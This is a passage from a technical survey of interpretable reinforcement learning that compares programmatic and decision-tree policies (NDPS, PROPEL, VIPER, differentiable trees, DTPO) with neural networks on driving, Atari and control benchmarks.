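| NDPS without ifs | 1:01.60 | 2:45.13 |
| NDPS without the network | 2:07.09 | None |
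| NDPS without step 3 | None | None |
| NDPS without the sketch | None | None |

The readable program was 13 per cent slower than the network on the easy track and 45 per cent slower on the hard one. Its rewards, which also depend on the car's angle and position, were 3 per cent lower on the easy track and 23 per cent lower on the hard one.

Without the sketch, the search found no good program for either track in twelve hours. The full policy language contains every program that the sketch allows, but good programs were too rare in it to find in that time. Without the network, the search still found a program for CG-Speedway-1, though that program took twice as long to complete a lap, and it found none for Aalborg. These results suggest that the sketch mattered more than the network, but two tracks and a fixed time limit are a narrow basis for measuring the difference.

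Without step 3, the search learned only from the network's own lap and failed on both tracks, which was worse than its result with no network at all. The likely reason is the well-known weakness of behavioural cloning that step 3 is meant to correct.

The if-statements, by contrast, hardly mattered. Removing them made the car 0.04 seconds slower on one track and about six seconds slower on the other. This is unsurprising because the first branch of the Aalborg program applies only in an extremely narrow strip along the middle of the track. A single PID controller for acceleration and another for steering drove nearly as well. For each controller, the learner had to find little more than a sensor and a handful of numbers.

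This makes it hard to classify NDPS as needing either few or many resources. Its policy is among the shortest in the literature, but someone had to know that PID control suits the task, and the twelve-hour search limit excluded the time spent training the network.

### Unseen tracks

Verma and colleagues argued that the sketch made the search feasible and might also produce drivers that cope better with new conditions, because it rules out complicated behaviour.

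The programs drove more smoothly than the network. On Aalborg, the standard deviation of the steering actions was 0.25 for the program and 0.90 for the network. The programs also coped better with faulty sensors. When the researchers blocked the RPM and TrackPos readings half of the time, the network crashed on Aalborg after 71 metres and the program after 1,477 metres. The test was demanding for the program because it used only those two sensors.

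The most striking result came from tracks that neither had seen in training.

| Trained on | Tested on | Network | NDPS lap time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CG-Speedway-1 | CG Track 2 | Crashed after 1,608 m | 1:40.57 |
| CG-Speedway-1 | E-Road | Crashed after 1,902 m | 1:51.59 |
| Aalborg | Alpine 2 | Crashed after 1,688 m | 3:16.68 |
| Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Crashed after 3,232 m | 3:19.77 |

The programs completed all four tracks, while the network failed on every one. This result soon became a standard argument for readable policies. For example, *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020) lists better generalisation among the reasons to prefer NDPS despite its slower laps.

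The comparison changed two things at once, however. The programs had a different form from the network, but they also drove more slowly, and a slow car is less likely to crash on an unfamiliar bend. Rajabpour, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2025), in *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies*, tested this explanation by training networks to be more careful. The reward at each time step was

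βV cos θ − |V sin θ| − V|d|

where V is the car's speed, θ is its angle to the track and d is its distance from the middle. The original experiments used β = 1. For a car pointing straight along the track, the reward reduces to V(β − |d|), so driving faster pays as long as |d| is below β. With β = 0.5, it pays only if the car stays twice as close to the middle. The new networks used this lower value but had the same 29 sensors as before.

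Many of the cautious networks never learned to complete a lap. Only 13 of the 30 trained on the easy track did, and only 4 of the 15 trained on Aalborg. But most of the successful networks could also complete new tracks. Of the 13 from the easy track, 76 per cent completed CG Track 2 and 69 per cent completed E-Road. All 4 from Aalborg completed both Alpine 2 and Ruudskogen, where they averaged 2:46 per lap, half a minute faster than the NDPS program.

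This refutes the claim that neural networks cannot transfer between these tracks, but it doesn't fully establish that speed was the cause. On the easy training track, the cautious networks averaged 1:17 per lap, whereas the NDPS program took just over a minute and still transferred. The sketch may therefore have helped in some other way, perhaps by restricting the program to very few inputs. The network's improvement also depended on human knowledge, because somebody had to realise that caution was needed and change the reward.

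Rajabpour and colleagues isolated the effect of inputs in Karel, a grid world where a simulated robot moves and handles markers. Earlier work had compared programs that received only the robot's immediate surroundings as input with networks, some of which received the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues gave a simple network the same local input as the programs, plus its own last action. They trained it on 8×8 or 12×12 grids and tested it on 100×100 grids, where it scored perfectly on four of the five tasks. LEAPS, the program-learning system from the earlier work, had scored perfectly on two, and a network that received the whole grid had scored close to zero on all five.

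A third task, getting a car out of a tight parking space, gave a less clear result. Two of the 30 programs solved all 100 of the harder test cases, and none of the networks did. On average, though, the networks solved 18 per cent of these cases and the programs 16 per cent.

They also proposed a new test that should favour programs: a maze with wide corridors, where following the wall does not work. A search guided by a language model produced a program that solved the maze at any size, while networks with a memory mostly failed. But this comparison has the same defect they found in earlier ones. The winning program reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, although in the task they describe, the agent senses only the cells around it.

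The 2026 version of the work, *Revisiting OOD Generalization in Programmatic RL*, distinguishes two conditions for success on unfamiliar problems. The chosen form of policy must be able to express a solution that generalises, and the learning method must be able to find it. The paper concludes that both programs and networks met the first condition on the older benchmarks, but that the networks needed changes in training to meet the second. The NDPS experiments fit this distinction well, because the sketch added nothing to what the language could express, yet without it the search found no working driver.

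### PROPEL: letting the network and the program take turns

NDPS copies a fixed network, so it shares the usual weakness of distillation. There may be no short program that behaves like the network, and in that case the closest copy may not be the program that drives best. Verma, Le and colleagues (2019) addressed this in *Imitation-Projected Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* with PROPEL, which starts from a program and trains the network to improve on it. Each round has three steps.

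1. Combine the current program π with a new network f, so that the action in state s is π(s) + λf(s). The number λ is small, so the network can only adjust what the program does.
2. Keep the program fixed and train the network with DDPG so that the combination earns more reward.
3. Search for a program that imitates the combination, using a DAgger-style loop as before. Discard the network and start the next round with this program.

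The network always stays close to what a program can express. Training also becomes more stable, because a working program already does most of the driving.

Verma and colleagues analysed the method as a form of gradient descent in which every step ends with a return to the set of allowed programs. Under their assumptions, the average cost over T rounds exceeds that of the best program in the language by an amount of the order of

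σ√(1/T + ε) + β

Here σ measures the noise in the estimated gradient, ε the error made when a program imitates the combination, and β the systematic error of the gradient (a different β from the one in the driving reward). Imitation errors do not accumulate from round to round. However, the proof assumes that the cost has no suboptimal local minima where a search could get stuck, which may not hold in a task like driving.

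PROPEL was tested on five tracks, with 25 runs per track. The table gives the median lap time in seconds, with the share of runs that crashed in brackets. A "Crashed" entry means more than half of the runs failed to complete a lap.

| Policy | G-Track | E-Road | Aalborg | Ruudskogen | Alpine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written PID program | 313 (0%) | 323 (0%) | 244 (0%) | 340 (0%) | 403 (0%) |
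| Network (DDPG) | 79 (24%) | 90 (28%) | 101 (40%) | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (92%) |
| NDPS | 108 (24%) | 127 (28%) | 163 (40%) | Crashed (68%) | Crashed (92%) |
| PROPEL, programs | 94 (4%) | 119 (4%) | 147 (12%) | 125 (16%) | 257 (16%) |
| PROPEL, trees | 78 (4%) | 79 (4%) | 110 (16%) | 119 (24%) | 236 (36%) |

NDPS had the same crash rates as the network it copies. A good sketch did not help when the network had not learned to drive. PROPEL's programs were faster than those of NDPS on the three easier tracks and also completed the two harder ones in most runs. The version in the last row, which learns decision trees with numerical outputs, was faster than the PID programs on every track but crashed more often on the three hardest.

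The first row is the most useful for judging the human contribution. It shows PROPEL's starting program, a simple PID controller that the researchers wrote by hand. This program drove very slowly but never crashed. Someone who knew about PID control could thus write a program that completed all five tracks without any learning, and learning then made the car between about 1.6 and 3.3 times as fast. When Verma and colleagues started PROPEL from a DDPG network instead, its crash rates on Ruudskogen and Alpine 2 went back to 68 and 92 per cent. PROPEL did not need a good network at the outset because it relied on a program that could already drive.

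It did not remove the need for neural training either, because every round trains a new network. But the researchers ran the experiments on an ordinary workstation with one graphics card.

PROPEL's programs transferred to new tracks less well than the 2018 results might suggest. Five tracks give 20 pairs of a training track and a different test track. The PID programs completed a lap in 10 of these, and the networks in 2. Programs trained on the two easiest tracks crashed on all three harder ones. The NDPS program trained on Aalborg had completed Alpine 2 in 2018, but most of PROPEL's faster Aalborg programs crashed there. This agrees with a conjecture by Rajabpour and colleagues that both methods would lose their advantage on new tracks if they found faster programs for the training tracks.

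### Sketches written by a machine

The TORCS sketch was useful because it suited one task, so a new task would normally require a new sketch. Gumin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search*, list this as a limitation of earlier work. Their method does not copy a network, and it uses a single language for 14 games, from mowing a lawn to football.

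A coding agent based on a large language model writes the sketch, which gives the general structure of a policy but leaves gaps. An ordinary search program fills the gaps by exhaustively testing short expressions in the game. The search alone did better than the agent alone, although it ran on a single laptop processor. The combination did substantially better than either.

This automates the work that NDPS left to a person, but it still relies on human priors. Gumin and colleagues designed the language around what game characters need, with built-in functions for measuring the distance to obstacles and for choosing the best direction by a given criterion. They also wrote dozens of rules that exclude redundant or unhelpful expressions from the search. This preparation serves 14 games instead of one, so the human effort per task is much smaller, but the method requires running a large language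 model.

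## Decision trees copied from a neural network: VIPER

NDPS needed its sketch to find a working driver. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018), published the same year, introduced VIPER, which uses no sketch. Instead, a standard algorithm for learning decision trees determines the shape of the policy, choosing every test and threshold from data. VIPER makes up for the missing sketch by taking more information from the neural network. It needs the network's actions, as DAgger does, and also its Q-function.

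VIPER stands for "Verifiability via Iterative Policy ExtRaction". Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted policies that a computer could prove safe, which is a separate matter from whether a person can read them.

### Weighting states by the cost of a mistake

A small tree can't match a neural network in every state, so it will make some mistakes. DAgger treats all mistakes as equally bad. VIPER gives each state a weight that depends on how much the agent could lose there:

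w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

V(s) is the return from state s if the oracle stays in control. The second term is the return if the agent takes the worst action and the oracle then takes over. The table gives invented values for two situations in Pong.

| State | Q(up) | Q(stay) | Q(down) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball moving away from the player | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Ball about to pass the paddle | 0.80 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 1.00 |

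The second state has 50 times the weight of the first because a mistake there loses a point, while any action in the first state is nearly as good as the best one.

Suppose the data contain 900 harmless states and 100 critical ones. Tree A is wrong in 90 of the harmless states, and tree B is wrong in 30 of the critical ones. DAgger selects B because it makes fewer mistakes. VIPER weights the mistakes, which gives a total of 90 × 0.02 = 1.8 for A and 30 × 1.00 = 30 for B, so it selects A.

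The weight depends on the worst action, which may not be the one the tree takes. If staying put in the second state were worth 0.79, the weight would still be 1.00, even though confusing "up" with "stay" would barely reduce the expected return.

### The loop and its guarantee

VIPER follows DAgger's loop but weights the data before it fits each tree. A round has three steps.

1. Collect and label states as in DAgger, from the oracle's own episodes in the first round and from the latest tree's episodes after that.
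2. Draw a new training set at random from all the data gathered so far, giving each state a chance proportional to its weight.
3. Fit a decision tree to this training set with CART, a standard algorithm that builds a tree from the top down. At each point it picks the test on a single feature that best separates the actions.

After a fixed number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. VIPER applies the weights only in step 2. A state with 50 times the weight of another appears about 50 times as often in the training set, so CART needs no modification.

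Some networks, such as those trained with PPO, have no Q-function, so Bastani and colleagues instead use the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action. The weight then reflects how much more probable some actions are than others, which is a less direct measure of how much a mistake would reduce the total reward.

The guarantee improves on DAgger's penalty of uTε_N, where u is the most that a single departure from the oracle can cost. If one mistake can forfeit all later rewards, u can be as large as the number of steps T, and the penalty can again grow with T². For the weighted method, Bastani and colleagues prove that some policy in the sequence has an expected cost of at most

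J(oracle) + Tε_N + a term that does not grow with T, apart from logarithmic factors

Here ε_N is the average weighted error of the best policy in the chosen class. A copy can make many harmless mistakes and still do nearly as well as the oracle, provided it is accurate in the critical states. The number of rounds required by the proof grows with the square of the episode length.

However, the theorem applies to Q-DAgger, a more general method, and not to VIPER itself. It assumes a convex (bowl-shaped) error measure, which decision trees don't have, so Bastani and colleagues describe their use of CART as a heuristic.

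The paper also gives an example of how counting a policy's disagreements with the oracle can be a misleading way to judge it. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor. A reward of T lies just below a square near the left end, and a slightly smaller reward lies at the right end. The oracle walks left and steps down at that square. A policy that always goes left agrees with the oracle everywhere on its path except at that square, where it misses the reward and earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the oracle almost everywhere but earns nearly as much as the oracle.

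The loss V(s) − Q(s, π(s)), which uses the action the policy takes, ranks these two policies correctly. VIPER's simpler weight would not, because in almost every square of the corridor, trying to step down where there is no opening ends the episode with no reward. The worst action is therefore about equally bad everywhere, so the weights are nearly equal.

### Proofs about Pong and a balancing pole

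For Atari Pong, Bastani and colleagues used a DQN oracle that worked from the screen image and won every game 21–0. The tree instead received the ball's position and velocity and the position and motion of the player's paddle, all extracted from the image. After 80 rounds of 10 games each, VIPER produced a tree with 769 nodes that also won 21–0. The human-chosen inputs left out the opponent's paddle, so the tree could not learn the known fault of following the opponent instead of the ball.

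They then measured robustness, which is how far the inputs can change before the tree's action changes. Each leaf of a tree covers a box-shaped region of states, so a program can calculate the distance from a state to the nearest leaf with a different action. The calculation took just under 2.9 seconds for each of five states. On a neural network with the same inputs, the verification tool Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour.

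This shows that trees are easier to verify, but not that they are easier to read. Kohler and colleagues object to using verification times as evidence of interpretability, because the tools that verify trees and networks are very different programs.

A robust policy can still play badly. To prove that a policy never loses, a verifier needs the exact rules for how the game changes from one step to the next. Bastani and colleagues did not have these rules for Atari Pong, so they built a toy version with a wall in place of the opponent and a paddle at the bottom of the screen. VIPER's tree for this game had 31 nodes and survived all 250 steps in tests.

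The proof had to show that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always gets back there within 40 steps. If it does, the same argument applies again, and the game never ends. The researchers wrote this claim as logical constraints and gave it to Z3, a program that either proves such a claim or finds a counterexample. Z3 found a counterexample, because when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and could miss it.

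Adding a test at the top of the tree to choose a safer action in the problem region fixed the fault, and so did making the paddle slightly longer. Z3 then proved in under five seconds that the player never loses. The proof therefore applies to a repaired system, not to the tree exactly as VIPER produced it. Ordinary testing had not revealed the fault, and the tree's structure made it possible to correct by hand.

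The third task was to balance a pole on a cart while moving the cart to the right. A tree with one test and two leaves earned the maximum reward. Z3 took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up. The proof covers only the first ten time steps and uses a simplified model of the physics.

Bastani and colleagues also wanted the controller to be stable, meaning that it returns the pole to upright after a small disturbance. Neither the network nor the tree copied from it was stable, because the reward only required the pole not to fall. They therefore copied a conventional control algorithm instead, which uses a model of the physics and so requires someone to supply the equations of motion. The new tree had a single test, with a linear formula in each leaf. Proving that it was stable near the upright position took 3.9 seconds.

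### Smaller trees, but not small ones

Bastani and colleagues compared VIPER with plain DAgger on Atari Pong. The table shows the size of the smallest tree that reached each score, counting both tests and leaves.

| Score (out of 21) | VIPER | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 nodes | 127 nodes |
| 20 | 127 nodes | 3,459 nodes |
| 21 | 769 nodes | 7,967 nodes |

VIPER's trees were much smaller at every score. But raising the score from 20 to 21 made its tree six times as large, so a reader who could accept 20 would have far less to read.

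The 769-node tree contains 384 tests and 385 leaves. No path has more than 16 tests, so a person could work out one decision by hand, but understanding the whole policy means keeping track of all the leaves and how they fit together. Kohler and colleagues similarly argue in their INTERPRETER paper that people can trace which tests led to an action in a VIPER tree, but that deep trees are too complicated to simulate.

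Trees for harder tasks can be much larger. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned 96 per cent of the network's reward. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) reports trees with about 1,800 tests per agent at depth 15 and about 4,200 at depth 20. A person can't go through thousands of leaves one by one, though a verification program can.

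### Why copied trees grow

One reason is that a CART tree tests only one quantity at a time. A sensible rule for Pong is to move up if the ball is above the paddle. On a graph of ball height against paddle height, the border between "up" and "down" is a diagonal line. The tree can only divide the graph with horizontal and vertical lines, so it has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase. Following the line to within an eighth of the screen's height takes about eight steps, and doubling the precision doubles the number of steps.

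The problem gets worse if the border depends on more quantities. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) proves that if the range of each of d quantities is divided into B intervals, the number of cells along a slanted border grows in proportion to Bᵈ⁻¹. With ten intervals, the border crosses on the order of 10 cells for two quantities and 1,000 for four. The proof concerns rule lists, but a tree with single-feature tests also divides the states into boxes.

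The choice of features can affect the size of a tree more than the copying method does. Garrido-Merchán used decision trees to copy networks that had learned to find a key, open a door and reach a goal on an 8×8 grid. Some trees received the absolute coordinates of the agent and the objects, while others received relational features, such as whether the agent was facing the key.

| Features | Median leaves, CART | Median leaves, VIPER | Average return, CART | Average return, VIPER |
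|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relational | 17 | 14 | 0.968 | 0.969 |
| Coordinates | 359 | 387 | 0.612 | 0.505 |

The averages leave out the best and worst quarters of the runs. The relational trees also worked on 6×6 and 16×16 grids, where the coordinate trees scored zero. But the relational features contained a lot of human knowledge. One used a hand-written search for the shortest path to an object, so the small trees did not have to represent navigation.

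A tree also grows because it copies distinctions that make no difference to the reward. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Vos and Verwer, 2023) tested dtcontrol, a tool that reproduces a policy exactly. For a robot moving through a three-dimensional grid, dtcontrol's tree needed 68 tests to copy the best policy, but a different tree with 7 tests did equally well. Ringer and Tokic found that copied trees kept growing towards their limit of 1,024 leaves even in CartPole, where a handful of leaves would have been enough.

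### The best copy may not be the best policy

If a tree must be small, copying the best policy as closely as possible may be the wrong goal. Vos and Verwer tested this with OMDT, a method that searches directly for the tree with the highest return. It expresses the task and the tree as one large optimisation problem and uses a commercial solver to solve it. They compared OMDT with VIPER on 13 small tasks and gave VIPER a perfect oracle. Each tree could contain at most 7 tests, and both methods had up to two hours. In the table, 0 is the score of a random policy and 1 is that of the best possible policy of any size.

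| Task | VIPER | OMDT |
|---|---|---|
| Blackjack | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Frozen lake, 12×12 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| Tiger chasing an antelope | −0.10 | 0.52 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Tic-tac-toe against a random player | 0.80 | 0.43 |

OMDT matched or beat VIPER on 11 of the 13 tasks. On the frozen lake, the oracle often crossed the right-hand side of the map, and VIPER used some of its few leaves to copy what the oracle did there. But its small tree could not follow the oracle's complicated route and never reached that area. The remaining leaves were too few to avoid the holes on the left-hand side, where the tree did go. DAgger collects states from the learner, which should reduce this problem, but the oracle's own episodes remain in the data.

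The XOR result probably has a different cause. In that task, no single test is useful without a second one, and CART chooses its tests one at a time. A better tree-learning algorithm might therefore help VIPER on this task, even if its objective stayed the same.

OMDT cannot replace VIPER on every task, because it needs a complete list of states and the probability of every transition, whereas VIPER needs only a simulator and an oracle. OMDT also did worse on tic-tac-toe, the task with the most states, where the solver could not find a good tree within two hours.

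Garrido-Merchán gives further evidence that agreement with the network is a poor measure of success. In the key-and-door task, a list of logic rules chose the same action as the network in 91 per cent of states, compared with about 99 per cent for the relational trees. Yet on the 16×16 grid, the list earned 0.988, slightly more than either kind of tree.

### Does the weighting help?

In Bastani and colleagues' comparison with DAgger, the weighting seemed to make trees about ten times smaller. Kohler and colleagues could not reproduce this benefit on the original Atari Pong when they tested INTERPRETER in 2024. With the same number of nodes, weighted and unweighted trees performed about equally well on average. On simple control tasks, the weighting did not reduce the weighted error it is meant to minimise. Kohler and colleagues suggest three possible reasons.

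- The weighting may help only if the oracle has an accurate Q-function. Their Pong oracle was a PPO network, so they had to use the logarithms of its action probabilities instead.
- Their trees could test the difference between two features. This removes much of the staircase problem and may leave less for the weighting to improve.
- They limited the number of leaves, whereas Bastani and colleagues limited the depth. A depth limit of 16 still allows up to 65,536 leaves, so a tree can grow many unnecessary branches without exceeding it.

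The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations, but later results fit the first one. In 2025, Kohler and colleagues applied the weighting only to oracles that had a Q-function, and it gave the best results on Atari games with symbolic states. Plain DAgger did best on the simulated robots, where the weighting was not tested because it can't handle continuous actions. Garrido-Merchán used PPO oracles and found almost no difference between VIPER and unweighted trees. Their average returns differed by about two points in CartPole, where the maximum is 500, and by one point in Acrobot.

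These studies also differ in their tasks and types of tree, so the pattern is only suggestive. A direct test would copy the same DQN oracle with and without the weights, under each kind of size limit. For now, the tenfold reduction looks specific to one experiment rather than a general property of the method.

### Pruning a tree after copying it

Pruning can also shrink a tree that has already been copied. The best of the methods that Ringer and Tokic tested works as follows.

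1. Run the tree in the environment and count how often it uses each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least-used nodes and merge neighbouring leaves that have the same action.
3. Run the smaller tree and measure its average reward.
4. If the reward is high enough, keep the change. Otherwise, split the batch in half and try each half separately.
5. Stop when no further node can go.

The reward check matters because a node that the tree rarely uses may prevent a crash. VIPER's weighting is based on the same observation. In most of the tasks, the method with the reward check did better than limiting the tree's depth or removing splits that barely separated the actions.

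Ringer and Tokic call step 4 a "non-inferiority test". In medicine, where the term is common, such a test asks whether the data rule out a loss larger than some agreed margin. Here it only compares average rewards, without allowing for chance. The minimum acceptable reward after each step is

R_min = min(max(R_previous − Δ, Φ), R_original − Δ)

where Δ is the largest drop allowed in one step and Φ is a fixed lower limit. Because each tree is compared with the one before it, small losses can add up until the reward reaches Φ. A tree can thus pass every test and still end up much worse than the original.

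On the spacecraft-landing task, the 32-leaf tree mentioned earlier had lost 97 per cent of its leaves and 13 per cent of its average reward. It earned 78 per cent of the network's reward, compared with 62 per cent for a tree with 126 leaves and 64 per cent for one with 31. The rewards had standard deviations of about 90 to 160 points, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

In CartPole, the method reduced a tree from eight leaves to six without lowering its reward. In Acrobot, where the agent swings a two-part arm upwards, some pruned trees did better than the original. Reward generally declined gradually as pruning continued, then dropped sharply.

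Pruning helps less when the copied tree already performs much worse than the network. Even with 1,024 leaves, the trees earned only 56 per cent of the network's reward on half-cheetah and 46 per cent on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot. Ringer and Tokic think larger trees might do better on such tasks, but larger trees would be even harder to read.

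## Trees and rule lists of fixed shape, trained by gradient

VIPER copies a neural network because an ordinary decision tree has no gradient. But a tree can learn directly from reward, without an oracle, if its tests are gradual during training, so that every state goes partly down both branches. Researchers then turn the gradual tests into yes-or-no tests to make the policy readable. This step, called hardening here, can destroy much of what the tree has learned.

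### A tree with gradual tests

Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko proposed an early version of these trees in 1999 for ordinary prediction problems. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, adapted them to learning from reward. Each test has the form

μ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(β·x − φ)))

Here x is the list of quantities that describe the state, β gives each quantity a weight, φ is the threshold and α sets how steep the test is. The result μ is the share that goes down the "true" branch, and 1 − μ is the share that goes down the "false" branch. At the threshold, each branch gets half.

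A leaf's weight is the product of the shares along the path to it. Each leaf holds a probability for every action, and the policy averages these probabilities across the leaves, using the leaf weights.

An invented example is a tree with two tests for balancing a pole on a cart. The pole leans slightly left (lean = −1) but is swinging quickly right (spin = 3), and α is 1.

| Test | Weight on lean | Weight on spin | Threshold | β·x − φ | Share "true" |
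|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0 | 1.4 | 0.802 |
| Second | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 | −0.7 | 0.332 |

The "true" branch of the first test ends in leaf A, which pushes the cart right with probability 0.9. The "false" branch leads to the second test, whose branches end in leaf B (right with probability 0.7) and leaf C (right with probability 0.2). The leaf weights are 0.802 for A, 0.198 × 0.332 = 0.066 for B and 0.198 × 0.668 = 0.132 for C. The probability of pushing right is therefore

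0.802 × 0.9 + 0.066 × 0.7 + 0.132 × 0.2 = 0.79

Every number in the tree now affects this probability smoothly. Silva and colleagues could therefore train their trees with PPO, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than expected and less likely if it turned out worse.

A state's influence on a test's threshold is proportional to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the share that goes one way. This is 0.25 at the threshold but only about 0.01 when 99 per cent goes one way. A steeper test is closer to the yes-or-no test that will eventually replace it, but fewer states have much influence on its threshold during training.

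Silva and colleagues also asked whether such trees should learn action probabilities directly or estimate Q-values. They analysed a corridor of four states in which the agent should always move towards the middle, so the correct threshold is 2.5. With Q-learning, the updates cancelled out at five thresholds, and training could get stuck at the four incorrect ones. When the tree learned the policy directly, the updates cancelled out only at about 2.465. They chose PPO because of this tiny example.

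They trained rule lists the same way. A rule list is a lopsided tree in which the "true" branch of every test leads straight to an action and the "false" branch leads to the next rule.

### Back to yes-or-no tests

Silva and colleagues harden a trained tree in three steps.

1. In each test, keep only the quantity with the largest weight.
2. Divide the threshold by that weight, so that the test compares one raw quantity with one number.
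3. In each leaf, keep only the most probable action.

In the example, hardening turns the first test into "lean > 0" and the second into "spin > 4", where the threshold is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The pole's lean is −1 and its spin is 3, so both tests are false, the state reaches leaf C, and the cart moves left. The gradual tree would have moved the cart right with a probability of 79 per cent. Its first test also used the pole's spin, which hardening removed from that test.

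Hardening the tree can change its action even if every test uses a single quantity. Suppose each of the two tests sends 60 per cent of the weight it receives to "false". The hardened tree goes to leaf C, although C had only 36 per cent of the weight and the other two leaves may have agreed on a different action.

### How much was lost

Silva and colleagues tried the method on four tasks: balancing the pole, landing a spacecraft, following two spreading wildfires with two drones, and hunting enemies with three soldiers in the computer game StarCraft II. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better.

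| Policy | Cart pole | Lunar lander | Wildfire | StarCraft II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 500 | 87.7 | −86.7 | 6.6 |
| Tree, gradual | 500 | 97.9 | −32.0 | 6.6 |
| Tree, hardened | 499.5 | −88 | −36.4 | 4.2 |
| Rule list, gradual | 500 | 84.5 | −32.3 | 11.3 |
| Rule list, hardened | 414.4 | −78.4 | −39.8 | 0.7 |
| Tree copied from the best policy | 66.3 | −280.9 | −67.9 | −3.0 |

Hardening the tree reduced its reward only slightly on cart pole and wildfire, but hardening ruined both lunar-lander policies. In StarCraft II, the gradual rule list was the best policy, but hardening it cut its reward by 94 per cent.

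The two baselines were weak. The best networks on cart pole and lunar lander had no hidden layers, so they were little more than weighted sums of the inputs. Later work trained networks that scored about 240 on lunar lander. The copied trees were trained on a single batch of recorded actions, without the corrections that DAgger and VIPER make. VIPER's trees scored between 367 and 480 on cart pole in later comparisons, so the sevenfold advantage that Silva and colleagues report on that task is weak evidence about copying in general.

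The wildfire tree shows why hardening may be worth some loss in performance. The hardened tree checks only how far north and west the fires are, and never sends the drones south or east. This works well in the simulator, where fires always spread from the south-east to the north-west. A reader can quickly see from the tree that the drones could not follow a fire that spread the other way.

People supplied some of the knowledge in advance. The wildfire policy receives six prepared inputs, including which fire is closer. For StarCraft II, Silva and colleagues replaced the game's images and mouse controls with 37 numbers and 10 actions, such as "attack nearest enemy".

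### Choosing the shape in advance

The gradient adjusts the tests and the actions but cannot add or remove a test, so someone has to choose the depth of the tree or the length of the list beforehand. Silva and colleagues tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves and lists with 1 to 32 rules, for a total of 11 shapes per task. The best gradual tree had 32 leaves on lunar lander and wildfire but only 8 in StarCraft II.

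Silva and colleagues' lunar-lander rule list shows what can happen when the shape is too large. The best gradual list had 16 rules. After hardening, many of them could never apply, because earlier rules already caught every state they covered. For example, if one rule applies whenever the height is above 0.5, a later rule for heights above 0.6 is useless. Silva and colleagues removed such rules from the printed version, but it still controlled the lander poorly, scoring −78.4.

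Kohler, Akrour and Preux (2026), in *Limits of reinforcement learning for decision trees in Markov decision processes*, describe the general difficulty. A tree that is too large needs pruning afterwards, while one that is too small may be unable to represent any good policy. The designer doesn't know which is the case until training is over. (Some methods learn the shape as well, by making the addition of a test one of the agent's actions.)

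A complete tree also wastes tests, because each extra level doubles the number of leaves whether or not they are needed. *Interpretable reinforcement learning for heat pump control through asymmetric differentiable decision trees* (2025) describes a method that builds a lopsided tree step by step. Given enough tests, these trees came closer than complete trees of the same size to the reward of the policy they were copying. They also trained more steadily, because in a complete tree all the tests change at once, and a change near the top can alter which states reach the lower tests. But the method needs an oracle, so it loses the main advantage of training on reward.

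### Fifteen people and a balancing pole

Silva and colleagues also tested whether people could use the hardened policies. They gave 15 participants an online questionnaire with three cart-pole policies: a tree, a rule list and a neural network. For each policy, participants received five states and worked out which action the policy would take in each. This is close to Lipton's idea of simulatability. Participants then rated statements such as "The model's logic is easy to follow" on a scale from 1 to 7.

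Participants rated both the tree and the list significantly higher than the network, and they finished significantly faster with either (p < 0.0001 in each case). The study did not test whether they also made fewer mistakes.

Silva and colleagues had simplified the network to make the arithmetic less frustrating, reducing its weights to zeros and ones and removing its activation functions. When they showed participants the full network after the questionnaire, participants consistently said they would have given up on it. The real difference in effort was therefore probably larger than the measured one. However, cart pole has only four input quantities and a very short solution, so the results may not carry over to a tree with 32 leaves.

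### DTPO: refitting an ordinary tree

*Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Vos and Verwer, 2024) presents DTPO (Decision Tree Policy Optimization), which uses the gradient only to determine what the tree should have predicted. An ordinary tree-learning algorithm then fits a new tree to those predictions, so the method needs no gradual tests.

1. Start with a single leaf that gives every action the same probability.
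2. Run the current tree for 10,000 steps and estimate how much better or worse each action was than expected.
3. For every state visited, shift the action probabilities in the direction that would increase reward. These shifted values are the targets.
4. Fit a completely new regression tree to the targets, with at most 16 leaves.
5. Keep the new tree if it improves the training objective, and return to step 2.

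Suppose the tree gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each in some state, and the agent goes right and does one unit better than expected. With a learning rate of 1, and taking the gradient for that state alone, the target probability for "right" becomes 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. To build the new tree, the algorithm searches for tests that separate states where "right" should become more likely from those where it should become less likely.

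Every ten rounds, DTPO replaces the probabilities in each leaf with the single most probable action and measures how well the resulting tree performs. After 1,500 rounds, it returns the best of these deterministic trees. Rounding the probabilities in this way can still reduce performance, but DTPO compares the trees after rounding.

In DTPO, people set the maximum number of leaves and the algorithm decides where to put them. Kohler and colleagues group it with the methods that fix a tree's structure in advance, which is only partly accurate.

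Vos and Verwer compared DTPO with VIPER on 17 small tasks, limiting both to 16 leaves. They also trained a DQN, which served as VIPER's oracle, and a PPO network. The table shows some of the average returns.

| Task | VIPER | DTPO | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart pole | 367 | 494 | 306 | 493 |
| Cart pole, starting with the pole down | 444 | 414 | 599 | 517 |
| Pendulum, two actions | −207 | −628 | −154 | −149 |
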